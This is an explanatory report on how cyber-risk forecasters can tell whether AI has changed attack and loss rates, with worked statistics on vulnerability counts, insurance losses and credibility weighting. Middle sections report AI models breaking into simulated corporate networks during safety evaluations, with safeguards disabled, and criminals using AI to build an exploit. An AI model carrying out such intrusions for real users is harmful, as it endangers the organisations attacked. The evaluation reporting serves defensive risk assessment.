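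Much of the early error came from a change in how flaws were recorded. GitHub added 3,528 more entries than in the same months of 2025, largely by giving CVE numbers to flaws it had already listed elsewhere, and the security company VulnCheck added 811 more. The two increases total 4,339, about two-thirds of the 6,420 excess entries. Without them, the count would still have been 15% above the monthly forecasts, so the figures don't support Gamblin's claim that such cataloguing explains almost all of the overshoot.

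By autumn the main cause seems to have changed. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, quoted in KIberblick, thinks that AI-assisted searching drives most of the increase. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that researchers at the network company Cisco expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. If it does, a forecaster who refits the model to 2026 alone will later make errors in the opposite direction.

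Researchers have also spent more on searching. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that 21 organisations' disclosures of high-severity and critical software flaws were 262% above their 2025 level in May. These organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview through an Anthropic programme that offered up to $100 million in free use. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. When curl's maintainers tried Mythos Preview on the code library, which people had already searched heavily with other AI tools, the model found one minor flaw.

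### From disclosure to attack

A rise in disclosures gives the people who install fixes more work, but the flaws were in the software before anyone found them. The number of flaws that attackers use, or *exploit*, is a closer measure of harm, and it has risen much less.

| Source of the count | Exploited vulnerabilities | All disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months | +10% | +45% |
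| US government list, year on year | +37% | +105% |
| Google, monthly rate in January–August 2026 compared with 2025 | +67% | Not comparable |

The Google figure comes from 141 exploited vulnerabilities in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. All three counts rose, but they cover different periods and many of the same attacks.

Zero Day Clock argues that letting more organizations issue CVE numbers inflated the count of disclosed flaws but not the lists of exploited ones. This is mostly a fair reason to prefer those lists. However, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) links a jump in its own list from 2024 onwards to companies that had begun numbering flaws in WordPress plugins, so changes in recording can affect lists of exploited flaws too.

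The time from disclosure to exploitation is harder to interpret. VulnCheck found that the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, which suggests that attackers got faster. But over the same period, the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%, which suggests that they got slower.

A surge in disclosures can by itself lower the median age of newly exploited flaws. Suppose attackers start using 10 of every 1,000 flaws within six months of publication and another 10 in the six months after that. If 1,000 flaws are published every half-year, half of the newly exploited ones are less than six months old. If 2,000 are published in the latest half-year, attackers will start using 20 flaws less than six months old and 10 older ones in that period. The median age falls, even though attackers are no faster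 to exploit any given flaw.

VulnCheck also counted the flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 and 196 in the matching groups from 2025 and 2024. Such a count varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 14, which could have hidden a 10% rise but not a doubling. There was therefore no sign of a large increase in very fast attacks up to June.

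### Insurers' losses

Whether insurers' losses appear to rise or fall can depend on what they are divided by. US insurers' *loss ratio* for cyber policies, the share of premiums that goes to pay claims, rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025 (Hinton, 2026, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*). An insurer that predicted no change in the ratio would have forecast too low.

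Claims rose by 20% but policies rose by 33%, so claims per policy fell by about 10%. Premiums per policy fell by about 21%. An insurer that had predicted no change in claims per policy would have overestimated them. Cheaper policies explain the worse ratio without any increase in attacks, although the new policies may also cover smaller risks than the old ones.

These figures describe 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance prices were still falling in October 2026, despite warnings about AI from the head of JPMorgan. Prices depend on competition among insurers as well as their beliefs about risk, so falling prices are poor evidence that the risk is unchanged.

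Claims records can also hide AI's role. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-largest risk, but that it is not among the top 20 causes in insurance claims data. The insurer Allianz thinks most AI losses are recorded under other labels, such as cyber or product liability. If insurers start labelling them properly, recorded AI losses will jump even if actual losses stay the same.

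Past claims may be a poor guide to the worst year too. In *AI turns cyber from a frequency story into an accumulation one* (2026), Richard Ford of the analytics firm CyberCube argues that AI makes *accumulation*, many policyholders having losses at once, the main concern. Suppose an insurer with 1,000 policies averages 10 losses a year. That average could come from 10 separate losses every year, or from one event every 50 years that hits 500 policyholders. The single event could bankrupt the insurer after decades of excellent results.

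### Capability ahead of losses

AI systems' test results have changed more than the loss figures have. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, so they are weaker evidence of how well it can find new ones.

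The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a whole cyberattack. Attacking its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much 37% of the time.

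In December the institute published results for Zero Energy, a harder network with no deliberately planted route in. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, once in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50 of computing. The institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*), so its own forecast of AI progress was also too low.

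The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which leaves little doubt about its ability, but the conditions favoured the attacker. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public version.

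Even a model that criminals can use freely may not raise losses immediately. Suppose a gang can break into 10 companies a month but negotiate only 4 ransoms. If AI doubles the break-ins to 20, the gang still collects 4 ransoms a month until it can negotiate faster. Defenders can meanwhile use the same models to find and fix flaws. VulnCheck thinks that access to advanced models currently helps defenders more than attackers, while Epoch AI expects that if Mythos-level abilities were widely available, companies would have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

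The two views are compatible because one describes the present and the other a future with wider access. A forecaster who sees a jump in capability should therefore raise the probability of higher losses and widen the range of dates when they might begin, but should not assume that losses will rise in proportion to capability.

### A year of incident counts

Suppose the security team separately tracks serious break-ins, and a model fitted to data from before current AI predicts 2 a quarter. Over the next four quarters, the team counts 4, 3, 5 and 4. All four errors are positive, and the year's total is 16 instead of the predicted 8.

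Independent incidents at a constant average rate follow the *Poisson distribution*, in which the probability of k incidents is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!, where λ is the average. To compare an average of 4 with an average of 2, divide one probability by the other:

likelihood ratio for one quarter = (e^(−4) × 4^k) / (e^(−2) × 2^k) = 2^k × e^(−2)

Each incident doubles the odds that the incident rate has doubled, and each quarter that passes divides those odds by about 7.4. A quarter with two incidents therefore lowers the odds, and a quarter with three raises them very slightly. The last column starts from prior odds of 1 to 20, or a probability of about 5%.

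| Quarter | Incidents | Likelihood ratio | Running product | Probability of a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 10% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 3 | 5 | 4.3 | 10.2 | 34% |
| 4 | 4 | 2.2 | 22.0 | 52% |

The final likelihood ratio of about 22 turns prior odds of 1 to 20 into roughly even odds. A conventional test looks far more decisive because it leaves out the low prior odds. If the rate had not changed, 16 or more incidents would occur in a year only 0.8% of the time.

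Even the likelihood ratio of 22 applies only if the team knows the size of the increase. If the team considers increases of 50%, 100% and 200% equally likely, the average likelihood ratio is 13 and the probability of an increase is 39%.

Clustering weakens the evidence much more. One criminal campaign may cause several break-ins, for example by exploiting the same flaw in several offices. If 16 break-ins came from eight campaigns, and the usual eight break-ins a year come from four campaigns, the team has seen eight independent events where it expected four. The likelihood ratio is then 2^8 × e^(−4), or 4.7.

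| Average break-ins per campaign | Campaigns seen / expected | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 / 8 | 22 | 52% |
| 2 | 8 / 4 | 4.7 | 19% |
| 4 | 4 / 2 | 2.2 | 10% |

A team that can't trace break-ins to campaigns can use the variance of its old quarterly counts. If incidents are independent, the variance should be about equal to the average. If it is twice the average, the team can take the square root of the likelihood ratio as a rough correction, which again gives 4.7. This assumes campaigns are still the same size. If AI lets each campaign hit more targets, break-ins will rise without any increase in campaigns, and the correction will hide a real change.

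### When nothing happens for years

Some disasters are so rare that a forecaster may never see a run of errors. Suppose a catastrophic cyberattack used to happen once in 50 years on average, and AI may have raised the rate to once in 10 years. Each year without an attack multiplies the odds of the higher rate by e^(−0.08), or about 0.92.

| Years without a catastrophe | Probability of the higher rate, starting from 50% |
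|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 30 | 8% |

A single catastrophe would multiply the odds by five, and 20 quiet years would not be enough to offset that. Five quiet years are therefore very weak evidence that the old model still works.

Forecasts of biological disasters can become outdated as AI improves. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but further testing showed that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025. The estimate should therefore have risen fivefold, based on the experts' own forecasts.

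No epidemic prompted that revision, and waiting for outcomes would have taken too long. If the annual risk were either 0.3% or 1.5%, it would take about 250 years without an epidemic to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of the lower figure. The 1.5% estimate is weak because nobody can check it against outcomes, and because doing well on a written test is much easier than making a pathogen. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models and screening of synthetic DNA orders could bring the risk back to 0.4%. Their study is most useful as an example of agreeing on a revision before the evidence arrives.

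### Near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can reveal a change sooner. If a company usually has three a year and then has nine, the likelihood ratio for a tripled rate over an unchanged one is 3^9 × e^(−6), or about 49. One year can therefore provide strong evidence, provided that the near misses are independent and the company looks for them as hard as before.

In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had used AI to build a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw, which they planned to use in a mass attack. Their own mistakes probably spoiled the plan, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The case is good evidence that criminals can now do this, but not of how often they try. Google recognised the AI's work partly from a severity score that the model had invented. More careful criminals would remove such traces, so there may have been undetected cases before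 this first confirmed one.

A rise in near misses doesn't always mean a rise in danger. If defenders get better at stopping attacks halfway, some attacks that would have caused losses become near misses instead. A company should therefore track near misses and losses together. If both rise, the risk has probably grown. If near misses rise while losses fall, better defence explains the change at least as well as greater danger does.

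### Outcomes that arrive late

Recent figures for exploited flaws are incomplete, because attackers may start using a flaw months or years after it is published. Someone who compares this year's flaws with those from 2023 will see fewer exploited so far and may conclude that the risk has fallen. VulnCheck therefore marks its recent groups of flaws as incomplete. Zero Day Clock compares each year with earlier years at the same point in the calendar, which removes some of the bias.

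Insurers often scale up early figures to estimate the final total. Suppose that in the past, 40% of a half-year's exploited flaws had come to light by the end of that half-year. If 200 have come to light now, the insurer would predict a final total of 500. But the 40% also comes from data from before current AI. If AI has sped up attackers so that half of the cases now appear early, the true total will be 400 and the forecast will be 100 too high. An early rise can mean more attacks or only earlier ones, and the insurer has to wait for later figures to find out which.

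Some companies watch a model's inputs while they wait for outcomes. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated waits of 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators detected every simulated change in the inputs, but detected nothing when only the relationship between the inputs and fraud changed.

AI could easily cause a change of that second kind. An insurer may price a policy using a company's size, industry and backup systems. If better AI makes the same company easier to attack, none of those inputs will change. The insurer therefore needs to observe at least some outcomes quickly, for instance by paying testers every quarter to attack a random sample of its customers, with their consent.

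### Blending an old model with new data

Actuaries have long had to set prices for customers with only a few years of claims. Their solution is *credibility weighting*, which averages the old estimate and the new data:

new forecast = Z × recent average + (1 − Z) × old forecast

In the version that the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann published in 1967, the weight Z on the new data is n/(n + k), where n is the number of new periods. The constant k is the variance of the counts around a customer's true average, divided by the variance of the true averages among similar customers. The new data therefore gets less weight when counts are noisy and more when customers differ widely.

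The security team's old forecast is 2 break-ins a quarter, and the recent average is 4. If incidents are independent, an average of 2 implies a variance of 2. If the true averages of similar companies have a standard deviation of 1, their variance is also 1, so k is 2/1 = 2. Four quarters of data then get a weight of 4/(4 + 2), or 67%, which makes the new forecast 3.3 break-ins a quarter.

| Variance of quarterly counts | Standard deviation of true averages | Weight on the new data | New forecast |
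|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (independent) | 1 | 67% | 3.3 |
| 2 (independent) | 0.5 | 33% | 2.7 |
| 4 (clustered) | 1 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 4 (clustered) | 0.5 | 20% | 2.4 |

An older actuarial rule gives full weight to new data only after 1,082 claims, enough for the observed frequency to fall within 5% of the true one 90% of the time. With fewer claims, the weight is the square root of the number of claims divided by 1,082. Sixteen incidents would get a weight of 12%, giving a forecast of 2.2. The rule is based only on how noisy the new data are, not on how doubtful the old model has become, so it is a bad choice after a suspected regime change.

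Credibility weighting is a form of partial correction. Bühlmann's version has a weakness here because actuaries usually estimate k from past records, and the spread of true averages between companies in 2023 does not measure how far AI could since have moved all of them together. If the team thinks such a move is plausible, it should choose a larger spread before looking at the latest counts. If incidents are independent, raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1 doubles the weight on the four new quarters, from 33% to 67%.
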